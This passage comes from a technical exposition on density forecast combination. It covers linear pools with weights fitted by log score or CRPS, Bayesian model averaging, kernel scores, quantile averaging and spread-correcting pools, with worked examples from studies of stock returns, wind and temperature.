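The computation needed for each update grows only in proportion to the number of components, so large panels are feasible. Conflitti and colleagues applied the method to 63 participants in the European Central Bank's survey, refitting the weights each quarter on the latest five years of data. For inflation, the fitted pool had an average log score of 1.93 on later outcomes, against 2.17 for equal weights, a difference of 0.24 with a standard error of 0.10. For output growth, the difference was 0.01, with a standard error of 0.02.

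With 63 weights and about twenty outcomes, more than one set of weights may minimise the score. All such sets give the same pooled densities at the past outcomes, but they can give different forecasts for the next quarter.

### Why a clearly worse model can keep positive weight

B gets nearly a quarter of the pool even though its average loss is 0.39 higher than A's. The ratio of B's density to A's is 0.25 in six cases and 3 in the other four. B has the worse log score because the geometric mean of these ratios, 0.68, is below one. It still gets a positive weight because their arithmetic mean, 1.35, is above one.

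If B is given a weight of 0.05, the pooled density for the six outcomes falls from 0.4 to 0.385, a loss of about 4%. For the other four it rises from 0.1 to 0.11, a gain of 10%. B is useful because it does well where A does badly, and a given proportional gain in density improves the log score by the same amount whether the density is low or high.

In a pool of two models, the one with the better log score always gets positive weight, because an arithmetic mean is never below the geometric mean of the same numbers. The worse model also gets positive weight if it occasionally outperforms the better one by a large enough margin.

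There is also reason to expect this when every component has the wrong shape. Mitchell and Hall (2005), in *Evaluating, comparing and combining density forecasts using the KLIC*, note that a pool of normal distributions with different means and variances can be skewed and can have heavier tails than any normal distribution. Someone with only normal forecasts of a heavy-tailed quantity can approximate its tails by putting some weight on a forecast that is usually too wide. This flexibility is a disadvantage if the true distribution is normal, because a pool of different normals generally isn't normal.

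### All the weight on one model

When the component models are similar, the fitted pool often gives all the weight to one of them. For two models A and B, let δₜ be the relative advantage of A at date t, defined by fₐ(yₜ) = (1 + δₜ)f_b(yₜ). A gets positive weight if the average of δₜ is above zero, and B does if the average of 1/(1 + δₜ) is above one. For small δₜ, the second condition means roughly that the average of δₜ is below the average of δₜ². If the densities typically differ by 10%, A's average advantage must therefore lie between zero and about 1% for both models to get positive weight. In a short record, the average will usually fall outside that range by chance.

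*Practical considerations for optimal weights in density forecast combination* (Vasnev and Pauwels, 2013) works out the weights for two models and one or two past outcomes. With one outcome, the model that gave it the higher density gets all the weight. With two outcomes, both models get positive weight only 2.9% of the time if relative advantages are spread evenly between −10% and 10%, and 6.9% of the time if the range is −30% to 30%.

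Vasnev and Pauwels forecast whether the US Federal Reserve would cut, hold or raise its interest rate. They combined four models, each using one indicator: money supply, unemployment claims, consumer confidence or new manufacturing orders. For the first 41 of 67 meetings, the fitted pool gave all the weight to the unemployment claims model. Over the whole period, that model had an average log score of 1.10 (lower is better), worse than two of the other three. The pool with fitted weights scored 0.88, compared with 0.86 for equal weights and 0.83 for weights inversely proportional to each model's past average loss. Vasnev and Pauwels recommend collecting a longer record of forecasts before relying on fitted weights.

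A weight of one on a model after a few outcomes is therefore weak evidence that the other models are useless. The models may just be alike, with one having scored slightly better by chance.

### The contrast with Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging also produces a weighted average of distributions, with each model's posterior probability as its weight. In the example, with equal prior probabilities, the posterior odds of A against B are the product of A's ten densities divided by the product of B's:

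4⁶ / 3⁴ = 4096 / 81 ≈ 51

So A gets a weight of about 98%. A pool with weights of 0.98 and 0.02 would have had an average loss of 1.464 on these outcomes, only slightly less than A would have had alone.

The two methods disagree because they assign different probabilities to the same record:

Bayesian model averaging: ½ ∏ₜ fₐ(yₜ) + ½ ∏ₜ f_b(yₜ)

Linear pool: ∏ₜ ( w fₐ(yₜ) + (1 − w) f_b(yₜ) )

In the Bayesian expression, a single model produced all ten outcomes, and only its identity is uncertain. A's four bad forecasts are evidence against A, but B's six are stronger evidence against B. In the pool, each outcome may come from either component, so B can receive weight for the four outcomes it forecast better.

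The difference grows with more data. If another ten outcomes repeat the same pattern, the odds rise to about 2,560 to one, while the fitted weight stays at 0.767. In general, as the sample grows, the posterior probability of the model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence tends to one, so Bayesian model averaging puts almost all the weight on that model, even if it is wrong and only slightly better than the others.

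This behaviour is right if one of the models is true, and Geweke and Amisano show that the pool then reaches the same answer. If A is the true distribution, the expected ratio of B's density to A's is ∫ fₐ(y) · f_b(y)/fₐ(y) dy = ∫ f_b(y) dy = 1. This exactly meets the condition for zero weight, so B's limiting weight is zero. The contrapositive, that neither model is true if both limiting weights are positive, is more useful in practice. Someone who is sure that one of the two models is correct would attribute B's weight of 0.233 after ten outcomes to estimation error, but few economists are that sure of their models.

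The method in Mitchell and Hall's 2005 paper is somewhere between these two. It starts from posterior probabilities but uses the difference in average loss instead of total loss. In the example, the odds of A are then e^0.392 ≈ 1.48, which gives A a weight of 0.60. These weights don't collapse onto one model as the record grows, but they also don't account for whether the models do well on the same occasions. B would get the same 0.40 if it had the same average loss but did badly on exactly the occasions when A did.

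### Six models of stock returns

Geweke and Amisano tested the approach on daily returns of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They used six models, each refitted on a rolling window of 1,250 trading days, about five years. Every model issued a distribution for the next day's return on 7,324 days between December 1976 and December 2005. The models differ mainly in how they treat volatility:

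- Gaussian: independent normal returns with a constant variance within each window.
- GARCH: normal shocks, with a variance that depends on its own recent level and on the latest squared shock.
- EGARCH: a version of GARCH that models the logarithm of the variance.
- t-GARCH: GARCH with shocks from Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails.
- SV, for stochastic volatility: a variance that follows its own random process.
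- HMNM, a hierarchical Markov normal mixture: returns that switch between hidden states, each of which is a mixture of normal distributions.

The totals below are log scores summed over all days, with weights fitted to the full sample:

| Model | Total loss alone | Weight in the pool of six | Pool's total loss without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 10,570.80 | 0 | 9,264.83 |
| GARCH | 9,574.41 | 0 | 9,264.83 |
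| EGARCH | 9,549.41 | 0.319 | 9,284.30 |
| t-GARCH | 9,317.50 | 0.417 | 9,280.34 |
| SV | 9,460.93 | 0 | 9,264.83 |
| HMNM | 9,336.60 | 0.264 | 9,296.08 |
| Pool of all six | 9,264.83 | | |

The pool beats t-GARCH, the best single model, by 52.67 in log score. EGARCH gets almost a third of the weight, although on its own it scores 232 worse than t-GARCH and considerably worse than SV, which gets no weight.

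The difference of 19 in log score between t-GARCH and HMNM corresponds to posterior odds of about 200 million to one in favour of t-GARCH. Averaging by posterior probability would therefore use t-GARCH alone instead, and give up the gain of 52.67. Geweke and Amisano note that, because of the rolling windows, these totals are not exactly the quantities in a formal Bayesian comparison, but the conclusion would hardly change.

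Spread over 7,324 days, that gain is 0.007 a day, so the pool's density at the outcome is about 0.7% higher than t-GARCH's in geometric mean. Moving from the Gaussian model to t-GARCH raises the density by about 19%. Pooling adds a modest improvement to a good choice of models, but finding the weights took only 0.22 seconds once the densities were available.

Because the full-sample weights use hindsight, Geweke and Amisano also refitted the weights every day using only earlier outcomes. This gave a total loss of 9,267.82, only 3 worse than with hindsight and 50 better than t-GARCH. The daily weights moved a good deal, and late in the period weight was still shifting from t-GARCH to EGARCH. The loss changed little because it is so flat near its minimum. Equal weights on EGARCH, t-GARCH and HMNM gave 9,265.62, slightly better than the daily refitted weights. In this application, knowing which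 three models to include mattered more than knowing their exact weights, but the choice of those three came from the full sample.

### A weight depends on the other models

The last column of the table ranks the three included models in the opposite order to their weights. HMNM has the smallest weight, but removing it lowers the log score by 31.25, compared with 19.47 for EGARCH and 15.51 for t-GARCH. When t-GARCH is removed, EGARCH and HMNM together can make up for much of the loss. They form the best pool of two models, with a log score 37 higher than that of t-GARCH alone. The other models in the set can't replace HMNM nearly as well as these two replace t-GARCH.

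Removing a model can also change which others have positive weight. Without EGARCH, the similar but worse GARCH enters the pool with a weight of 0.06. SV gets zero weight in a pool with t-GARCH but 0.287 in a pool with HMNM.

It is less obvious that a model can lose its weight when another one leaves, since there is then less competition. Geweke and Amisano prove that it can happen with four outcomes and three models:

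| Outcome | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Equal-weight pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The pooled density is 1 everywhere and each model's densities average 1, so every rⱼ equals one and equal weights are optimal. If model 3 is removed, model 1 gets zero weight and model 2 gets all of it, because the average ratio of model 1's density to model 2's is 0.995, which is below one. Model 1 had weight in the original pool because it does well exactly where model 3 does badly. Without model 3, it has no such losses to offset, and model 2 has the steadier record.

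With three or more models, the best single model can get zero weight. Suppose one model gives a density of 0.4 to each of two outcomes, a second gives 0.1 and 1.0, and a third gives 1.0 and 0.1. The first model has a total loss of 1.83, against 2.30 for each of the others. But an equal-weight pool of the second and third gives 0.55 to both outcomes, for a total loss of 1.20, and mixing in the first model would lower both densities.

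For these reasons, a zero weight does not justify discarding a model permanently, and the weights need refitting whenever the set of models changes. A model can safely be left out of the full pool if it gets zero weight when paired with each of the other models separately, because it would then also get zero weight in the full pool.

### What a pool implies about better models

Geweke and Amisano use a simulated process to show how much room for improvement may remain even when a pool beats its components. Each value is normal with variance 1, and its mean is 1 if the previous value was positive and −1 if it was negative. Two misspecified models ignore the previous value and assume a single normal distribution, one with a mean of at least 1 and the other with a mean of at most −1.

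| Forecast | Expected log score |
|---|---|
| Either model alone | 1.974 |
| Best pool, with equal weights | 1.866 |
| Mixture with means, variances and weights fitted together | 1.756 |
| True process | 1.419 |

When each model is fitted alone, its variance must be 3 to cover the half of the data that it places on the wrong side. Changing the pool's weights cannot narrow these distributions. When everything is fitted together, both variances fall to 1 because each component has to cover only its own half. No fixed mixture of the two can close the remaining gap, from 1.756 to 1.419, because it does not use the previous value.

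## Weights fitted with the CRPS and other kernel scores

The log score needs a density at the outcome, and many forecasts don't have one. A weather centre, for example, runs its model a few dozen times and issues the resulting values as a sample. The CRPS can score such a sample directly. It is also easy to minimise, because the total CRPS of a linear pool is a quadratic function of the weights.

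### A second form of the CRPS

The integral that defines the CRPS does not show clearly how the weights enter. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2024), in *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings*, work from an equivalent form:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast F. The first term, the average distance from the forecast to the outcome, would be an improper score on its own, because a forecaster could minimise it by putting all the probability on her median. The second term removes that incentive by rewarding spread.

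Suppose a forecast gives probability ½ to 0 and ½ to 4, and the outcome is 1. A draw is on average 2 away from the outcome, and two independent draws are on average 2 apart, so the CRPS is 2 − ½ × 2 = 1. The integral gives the same answer, because F equals ½ between 0 and 4, so the squared gap between F and the outcome's step function is ¼ over a length of 4.

A draw from a linear pool is a draw from component i with probability wᵢ. Therefore

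E|X − y| = Σᵢ wᵢ E|Xᵢ − y|

E|X − X′| = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ′|

The first expression is linear in the weights and the second is quadratic, so their sum over past dates is quadratic too.

Suppose two forecasters issue the single numbers 0 and 4 on each of two dates, and the outcomes are 1 and 2. With weight w on the forecast of 0, the losses are

first date: w + 3(1 − w) − 4w(1 − w) = 3 − 6w + 4w²

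second date: 2w + 2(1 − w) − 4w(1 − w) = 2 − 4w + 4w²

The average loss is 2.5 − 5w + 4w², which reaches its minimum of 0.9375 at w = 0.625. Equal weights give a loss of 1.0, and the better forecast alone gives 1.5. The best pool assigns probability 0.625 to the value 0 and 0.375 to the value 4.

### The quadratic programme

With more components, a computer has to find the minimum subject to the constraints on the weights. Some solvers for quadratic problems require a matrix that is positive semidefinite, meaning that the quadratic part is never negative for any weights at all. The matrix of distances above, with its minus sign, fails this test. Allen and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the distance with a similarity function:

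k(x, x′) = |x| + |x′| − |x − x′|

For two numbers with the same sign, k is twice the smaller absolute value. For numbers with opposite signs it is zero. The weights then solve

minimise ½ w′Aw + c′w, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + wₖ = 1

where

Aᵢⱼ = Σₜ E k(Xᵢₜ, Xⱼₜ′) and cᵢ = −Σₜ E k(Xᵢₜ, yₜ)

The extra terms |x| and |x′| cancel when the weights sum to one, so this objective differs from the total CRPS only by a constant. In the example, the only non-zero entry of A is 16, which pairs the forecast of 4 with itself, and c is (0, −6). With weight v on the forecast of 4, the objective is 8v² − 6v, which is smallest at v = 0.375, as before.

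If the forecasts are samples, E k(Xᵢₜ, Xⱼₜ′) is the average of k over all pairs made of one value from sample i and one from sample j, and E k(Xᵢₜ, yₜ) is the average of k between the outcome and each value in sample i. Three samples of 11, 21 and 51 values give 83² = 6,889 pairs per date, but because k is symmetric, only about half of them need to be evaluated.

After this step, the solver uses only A and c. With three components, these are a 3 × 3 matrix and three numbers, however many dates the record has. A new date only adds its own terms to them, whereas each update for the log score goes through every past date.

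As with the log score, the problem is convex. The matrix A depends only on the forecasts, and the outcomes enter only through the linear term c, so an unusual outcome can shift the minimum but not change the curvature of the loss.

### A reward for disagreement

Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, rearranges the pool's loss in a more informative way:

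loss of the pool = Σᵢ wᵢ CRPS(Fᵢ, y) − D, with D = Σ wᵢwⱼ d(Fᵢ, Fⱼ) over all pairs i < j

The divergence d(Fᵢ, Fⱼ) = ∫ (Fᵢ(x) − Fⱼ(x))² dx measures how far apart two component distributions are. For every outcome, the pool's loss equals the weighted average of the component losses minus a disagreement term D, which can be calculated before the outcome is known.

In the example, the components have average losses of 1.5 and 2.5, and the divergence between them is 4. At w = 0.625, the weighted average loss is 1.875 and D is 4 × 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.9375, so the pool's loss is 1.875 − 0.9375 = 0.9375.

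A pool can therefore never do worse than the weighted average of its components, though it can do worse than the best one. For two components with average losses S₁ and S₂ and average divergence d, the best weight on the first is

w* = ½ + (S₂ − S₁) / (2d)

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if this falls outside that range. Here it gives ½ + 1/8 = 0.625. The same formula gives the Bates–Granger weight under squared error, where d is the average squared gap between the two point forecasts.

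Disagreement is useful only if it does not reduce accuracy too much. If the second forecaster predicts 8 instead of 4, the divergence doubles to 8, but her average loss rises from 2.5 to 6.5. Her weight falls to 0.19, and the pool's loss rises to 1.22.

The formula also shows that fitted weights become erratic when the forecasts are similar. For two normal forecasts with standard deviation 1 and means 0.1 apart, d is only 0.0028, so a difference of that size in average CRPS, about half a percent of a typical value, is enough to give one forecast all the weight. The log score has the same weakness. In both cases the harm is limited, because similar forecasts give similar pools whatever the weights.

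### Other kernel scores and vector outcomes

These results do not depend on the absolute difference. A kernel score replaces it with another measure of dissimilarity L:

S(F, y) = E L(X, y) − ½ E L(X, X′)

L must be symmetric and non-negative, with L(x, x) = 0. It must also satisfy Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼL(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ 0 for any points xᵢ and any numbers aᵢ that sum to zero. This last condition makes the pool's loss convex, because the differences between two sets of weights sum to zero.

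| Dissimilarity between x and x′ | Kernel score |
|---|---|
| Squared difference | Squared error of the forecast's mean |
| Absolute difference | CRPS |
| 0 for the same category, 1 for different ones | Brier score |
| Straight-line distance between two vectors | Energy score |

All of these lead to a quadratic programme for a geometric reason. The similarity function k represents every distribution as a point in a space that may have infinitely many dimensions. A kernel score is half the squared distance between the forecast's point and the outcome's point. A linear pool's point is the weighted average of its components' points, so fitting the weights is a least-squares problem.

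Krüger points out that for a kernel score the divergence of F from G equals that of G from F, and that the log score and quantile loss lack this symmetry, so neither is a kernel score. Absolute error also lacks it, although the CRPS of a single-number forecast equals its absolute error. The two scores differ once we pool such forecasts, because the CRPS then scores a distribution over several numbers, while absolute error scores their average or some other single number.

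The energy score extends the method to vectors, such as wind speeds at several places. Suppose the outcome is always (0, 0) or (1, 1). Forecast A gives each of these probability ½, while forecast B gives probability ½ to each of (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both forecasts give 0 and 1 equal probability in each coordinate, so the pool's CRPS for each coordinate is 0.25 whatever the weights. But the energy score is 0.35 for A and 0.65 for B, and minimising it gives A all the weight because only A has the right dependence between the coordinates.

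Allen and colleagues note that the method works for any kind of outcome that has a suitable similarity function, including curves and networks. Versions of the CRPS that emphasise particular outcomes, such as high winds, are generally kernel scores too.

### Wind forecasts at 82 Swiss stations

Allen and colleagues tested the method on hourly wind speed forecasts, 1 to 33 hours ahead, from the three models that MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, used operationally. COSMO-1E has the finest spatial resolution and produces 11 values for each forecast. COSMO-2E is coarser and produces 21, and the global model ECMWF IFS is the coarsest and produces 51. The data cover 1,030 days at 82 stations, or 84,460 pairs of forecast and outcome for each model. They fitted the weights separately at each station on the first two years of data and tested them on the third.

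The equal-weight pool beat all three models at some forecast horizons but lost to COSMO-1E at others. The pool with fitted weights beat all three at every horizon. Allen and colleagues also tried two more flexible combinations. One gives each of the 83 sample members its own weight. The other sorts each model's values for every forecast and gives one weight to the smallest, another to the second smallest, and so on (the sorted values are called order statistics).

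| Comparison in the test year | Reduction in CRPS |
|---|---|
| Fitted pool against COSMO-1E, the best single model | 10–16% |
| Weighted members against the fitted pool | 3–6% |
| Weighted order statistics against the fitted pool | 10–18% |
| Weighted order statistics against the equal-weight pool | 20–30% |

The last two rows imply that fitting three weights per station, instead of using equal weights, reduced the CRPS by very roughly 10–15%. That is a large gain for this literature, but conditions were favourable. The record was long, and there were only three components, which differed clearly in accuracy.

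The gain from weighting order statistics comes mostly from correcting the models' errors. All three models predicted winds that were too strong, with too little spread. The fitted weights were largest on the smallest value, which shifts the distribution down, and on the largest value, which keeps it wide.

When Allen and colleagues corrected each model's mean and spread before combining the forecasts, the ordinary fitted pool improved little on COSMO-1E. Weighted order statistics still reduced the CRPS by around 10%. The central values now had the larger weights, because a pool of well-calibrated forecasts is too wide.

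As with the stock-return models, more accurate forecasts do not always get larger weights. Each model has a control run that starts from the best estimate of the current weather, and its other runs start from random variations on that estimate. The control run usually had the smallest squared error of any run but got the smallest weight. Allen and colleagues suggest that the other runs provide more information about the uncertainty. The disagreement term is consistent with this, since a central value tends to be close to all the others and so adds little disagreement.

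Similarly, after the correction, ECMWF IFS got the largest weight at most stations, although COSMO-1E was still more accurate. A likely reason is that the two COSMO models resemble each other, so they split the weight between them.

Allen and colleagues also treated the 82 stations as one vector and fitted the weights with the energy score. This gave COSMO-1E even more weight, and the fitted pool did about as well as COSMO-1E alone. Weighting individual members improved the energy score by a further 5–10%. Order statistics cannot be used here because vectors have no natural order.

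### When equal weights are optimal

The disagreement formula also gives conditions under which equal weights are the limiting weights, so that an unlimited record could not improve on them. Krüger shows that two conditions are sufficient for any kernel score:

- all components have the same expected loss;
- every pair of components has the same expected divergence.

If the component forecasts have equal expected scores, the weights affect the combination's expected score only through the disagreement term D, so the best weights maximise the expected value of D. If every pair of forecasts also has the same expected divergence d, that value is (d/2)(1 − Σwᵢ²), which is largest when the weights are equal. For unbiased point forecasts under squared error, the two conditions amount to equal error variances and equal correlations between errors.

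Equal accuracy is enough to make equal weights optimal when there are two components, because there is only one pair, but not when there are three. Suppose all three are equally accurate, but the first two are identical and the third has a divergence of 1 from each. Then D is w₃(1 − w₃), which is largest when the third forecast gets half the weight. Equal weights would give it only a third, because they count the duplicated forecast twice.

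The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Since the loss is convex, equal weights are optimal whenever the expected value of Sᵢ − (1/k) Σⱼ d(Fᵢ, Fⱼ) is the same for all k components. A less accurate forecast can therefore have the same optimal weight as the others if it differs enough from them. Suppose the first two forecasts have a divergence of 1 from each other and 1.3 from the third. Equal weights are then optimal if the third forecast's expected loss is 0.1 higher than that of each of the other two.

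Krüger ran a simulation to see how much departures from these conditions matter. The outcome is the sum of three variables and some noise. Each of three forecasters observes one of the variables and issues the correct distribution given what she knows. These are average CRPS values on new outcomes:

| Forecasters | Fitted on 16 outcomes | Fitted on 125 outcomes | Equal weights | Best forecaster alone |
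|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| One about 12% better | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.98–0.99 | 1.03 |
| One about 30% better | 1.01 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 1.01 |

With 16 outcomes, fitting the weights helped only when one forecaster was much better than the others, and even then the pool only matched that forecaster. With 125 outcomes, the fitted weights were at least as good as equal weights in every case.

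Someone who observed all three variables would score 0.68, far below any of these pools. The ideal weights for each date, given that day's forecasts, would lower the pool's score to 0.80–0.84, but no user has the knowledge needed to compute them. Krüger tried to approximate them by predicting each forecaster's loss from the current disagreement and spread. The resulting weights performed about as well as fixed fitted weights.

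Fitted weights gave mixed results on real data. Krüger used the energy score to combine two joint forecasts of two US inflation measures, one based on a survey of professional forecasters and one from a statistical model, with weights fitted to the latest 16 quarters. The fitted pool scored 1.10 for the current quarter, against 1.19 for equal weights, and 1.76 for a year ahead, against 1.70. Neither difference was statistically significant. In a second application, to the US dollar's exchange rate against four currencies, fitted weights were significantly better under the CRPS only for the Canadian dollar.

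### Weights that vary over the distribution

One forecaster may be good at the centre of the distribution and another at the tails. A linear pool with one weight per component cannot take advantage of this. Berrisch and Ziel (2021), in *CRPS Learning*, do so by means of a third form of the CRPS:

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫ QLₚ(F⁻¹(p), y) dp, with p running from 0 to 1

Here F⁻¹(p) is the forecast's p-quantile and QLₚ is the quantile loss at level p. Each level contributes its own loss, so each can have its own weights:

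F⁻¹(p) = w₁(p)F₁⁻¹(p) + … + wₖ(p)Fₖ⁻¹(p)

This formula averages quantiles, whereas a linear pool averages probabilities. With a weight of 0.625 on 0, averaging the single-number forecasts 0 and 4 gives a single-number forecast of 1.5. Its average CRPS for the outcomes 1 and 2 is 0.5, compared with 0.9375 for the best linear pool. In quantile averaging, a weight changes the value of a quantile, while a weight on an order statistic changes the probability of a value already in the sample.

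Berrisch and Ziel illustrate the method with a standard normal outcome and two poor forecasts. The first is normal with mean −1 and variance 1, and the second is normal with mean 3 and variance 4. If z is the standard normal quantile at level p, the average reproduces the true distribution exactly when the weight on the first forecast is

w(p) = (3 + z) / (4 + z)

This weight rises from 0.40 at the 1% level to 0.75 at the median and 0.84 at the 99% level. The normal distribution makes it possible to calculate the expected CRPS of each alternative:

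| Forecast | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|
| First forecast alone | 0.835 |
| Second forecast alone | 2.058 |
| Best linear pool, weight 0.76 on the first | 0.696 |
| Averaged quantiles, constant weight 0.75 | 0.572 |
| Averaged quantiles, weight varying with p | 0.564 |

Most of the gain over the linear pool comes from averaging quantiles, which cancels the opposite biases of the two forecasts. Letting the weight vary corrects the remaining fault, a standard deviation of 1.25 instead of 1, but lowers the loss by only a little over 1%.

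Berrisch and Ziel prove that the best varying weights are never worse in expectation than the best constant ones, and are strictly better unless the best weights are constant. The result covers only averages of quantiles, so it does not guarantee an advantage over the linear pool.

Forecasts are often available as 99 percentiles. Fitting the weights then means running a separate quantile regression for each percentile. The combined quantiles can come out in the wrong order, for example with the 60% quantile above the 61% quantile. Berrisch and Ziel recommend sorting them, which never increases the quantile loss.

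A bigger difficulty is the number of weights. Two components with 99 levels have 198 weights, or 99 if each pair must sum to one. Neighbouring levels should usually have similar weights, so Berrisch and Ziel smooth the weights across levels, either by building them from a few smooth curves or by penalising abrupt changes. A stronger penalty makes the weights closer to constant across levels.

They tested these options in 1,000 simulations of the example above, with 32, 128 and 512 outcomes and an algorithm that updates the weights after each outcome. Separate weights for every level beat constant weights only when there were enough outcomes. Smoothing improved on separate weights at every sample size, and the penalty gave the best results overall. The R package *Probabilistic Forecast Combination Using CRPS Learning* (CRAN, 2026) implements both the updating algorithm and quantile regression.

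*Multivariate Probabilistic CRPS Learning with an Application to Day-Ahead Electricity Prices* (2023) extends the approach to several outcomes. It chooses weights to minimise the CRPS summed over the outcomes. Unlike the energy score, this sum does not measure whether the forecasts capture the dependence between outcomes. The paper also reduces the number of weights, as a compromise between fully flexible and constant weights.

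## Fitting more than weights: combinations that also correct the spread

A linear pool can have the wrong spread whatever its weights. It is usually too wide, even when every component forecast is calibrated. The remedy is to add one or two parameters to the combination formula and fit it by minimising the same total loss.

### Two correct forecasts and a pool that is too wide

Suppose the outcome is Y = A + B + ε, where A, B and ε are independent standard normal variables. One forecaster observes A and issues N(A, 2), a normal distribution with mean A and variance 2. The other observes B and issues N(B, 2). Both forecasts are correct given what each forecaster knows. The first forecaster, for example, does not observe B + ε, which has variance 2.

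Both forecasts are also calibrated, meaning the outcome falls below the forecast's 10% quantile 10% of the time, below its median half the time, and so on for every level. Equivalently, the value F(Y), known as the probability integral transform or PIT, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A histogram of past PIT values should then be roughly flat. A hump in the middle means the forecasts are too wide, and a U shape means they are too narrow.

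The equal-weight pool has mean (A + B)/2. The error of this mean is (A + B)/2 + ε, which has variance 1.5. The pool's own variance is the average component variance plus the disagreement, meaning the spread of the component means around the pool's mean:

2 + (A − B)²/4, which averages 2.5

The pool therefore overstates the variance by 1.0, and its 90% intervals contain about 96% of outcomes. Changing the weights corrects this only if one forecaster gets all the weight. With weight w on the first forecaster, the error variance is 2 − 2w(1 − w), while the pool's average variance is 2 + 2w(1 − w).

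Knüppel and Krüger (2021) show in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool* that the pool's variance exceeds the expected squared error of its mean by twice the expected disagreement, provided that each component's variance matches its squared error on average. Disagreement counts twice because it lowers the squared error and raises the variance by the same amount.

Gneiting and Ranjan prove in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that if the components are calibrated and differ from one another, every linear pool that gives them all positive weight is too wide, meaning that its PIT has a variance below 1/12, the variance of a uniform variable. This follows because the pool's PIT is the weighted average of the component PITs, each of which has variance 1/12. Averaging lowers the variance unless the component PITs are perfectly correlated, and perfectly correlated uniform PITs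 would mean identical forecasts. In the example, the pool's PIT variance is 0.062 instead of 0.083.

The extra width of a linear pool is useful when the components are too narrow, and Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why linear pools have done well in practice. Knüppel and Krüger expect overly narrow forecasts mainly from people, who often underestimate uncertainty. A fitted statistical model usually has about the right variance, so a pool of such models tends to be too wide.

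### Two formulas with extra parameters

The spread-adjusted linear pool rescales each component around its own median μᵢ before averaging:

G(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ Fᵢ( μᵢ + (y − μᵢ)/c )

Values of c below one narrow the components, values above one widen them, and c = 1 gives the ordinary linear pool. In the A + B example, the expected log score is lowest at c ≈ 0.8. The average variance is then still about 1.8, because c does not change the distance between the component means. Changing c also cannot correct a bias that all the components share.

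The beta-transformed linear pool adjusts the pooled probability instead:

G(y) = B( w₁F₁(y) + … + wₖFₖ(y) )

g(y) = ( w₁f₁(y) + … + wₖfₖ(y) ) · b( w₁F₁(y) + … + wₖFₖ(y) )

Here B is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and b is its density. The two parameters work as follows:

- Equal values above one narrow the forecast. With α = β = 2, the curve is B(u) = 3u² − 2u³, so a pooled probability of 0.1 becomes 0.028, while 0.5 stays where it is.
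- Equal values below one widen it.
- Making α larger than β moves the forecast towards higher values. With α = 2 and β = 1, the curve is u², and the pool's median becomes the new 25% quantile. Making β larger moves the forecast down.

Taking minus the logarithm of g splits the log score into two parts:

−log( Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ(y) ) − log b( Σᵢ wᵢFᵢ(y) )

The first part is the log score of the ordinary pool. The second depends on the outcome only through the pool's PIT, and improves when the beta density resembles the histogram of past PITs. Minimising the total over past outcomes gives the weights together with α and β. The total is no longer guaranteed to be convex, so starting the search from several points is sensible.

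Gneiting and Ranjan prove that, even with equal weights, some choice of α and β gives a PIT variance of exactly 1/12, as long as the distributions are continuous and cover the same range. The spread-adjusted pool cannot always achieve this. Their theorem does not guarantee calibration, because a PIT can have a variance of 1/12 without being uniform. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* nevertheless concludes from it that the beta-transformed forecast will be calibrated.

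### Temperatures and stock returns

Gneiting and Ranjan fitted all three pools using the log score in two case studies. The first covers the daily maximum temperature at Seattle–Tacoma Airport, forecast two days ahead. Eight runs of a regional weather model, each using data from a different source, gave one point forecast each. Gneiting and Ranjan corrected each forecast for bias and turned it into a normal distribution with a fitted standard deviation of about 2°C.

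The second is the daily return on the S&P 500 between 1962 and 1995. One component is a t-GARCH model of the kind Geweke and Amisano used. The other is a moving-average model, which predicts the mean from the previous day's shock and keeps the variance constant.

| | Temperature | S&P 500 returns |
|---|---|---|
| Days in the estimation and evaluation samples | 500 and 559 | 4,133 and 4,298 |
| Fitted c | 0.768 | 0.940 |
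| Fitted α and β | 1.467 and 1.467 | 1.100 and 1.081 |
| Log score on later outcomes: best component | 2.041 | −3.458 |
| Linear pool | 2.010 | −3.469 |
| Spread-adjusted pool | 1.961 | −3.470 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 1.960 | −3.470 |

(The scores for returns are negative because daily returns are small numbers with densities far above one.)

For temperature, correcting the spread lowered the log score by 0.05, more than the gain from pooling itself. The linear pool's PIT variance was only 0.057 in the evaluation sample, and the beta transformation raised it to 0.072. For returns, the gain from the correction was 0.001. The two return models forecast nearly the same mean each day, so their disagreement did little to widen the pool.

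The extra parameter, c, also changed the weights. The linear pool gave the Canadian and Australian temperature forecasts weights of 0.005 and zero, whereas the spread-adjusted pool gave them 0.080 and 0.085. This is probably because every additional component widens a linear pool, and c can offset the widening.

### Weights for the mean and weights for the variance

In the A + B example, equal weights minimise the squared error of the mean, but they also maximise the excess variance. Knüppel and Krüger show that, because of this conflict, the fitted weights of a linear pool usually differ from the best weights for the mean.

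In one of their simulations, B has variance 1.5 instead of 1, so the forecaster who observes B is more accurate. The best weight on the forecaster who observes A is 0.4 for the mean, but 0.30 under the log score and 0.24 under a score that evaluates only the pool's mean and variance. Moving from 0.4 to 0.24 raises the mean squared error from 1.60 to 1.66, but lowers the pool's average variance from 2.80 to 2.58. Someone who used the fitted weights to judge who forecasts the mean best would therefore underrate the forecaster who observes A.

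Knüppel and Krüger propose the centred linear pool as a solution. It shifts every component to the pool's mean before averaging, which removes the disagreement from the variance without adding a parameter. In the simulation, the best weight under the mean-and-variance score with this pool is 0.37, close to the best weight for the mean.

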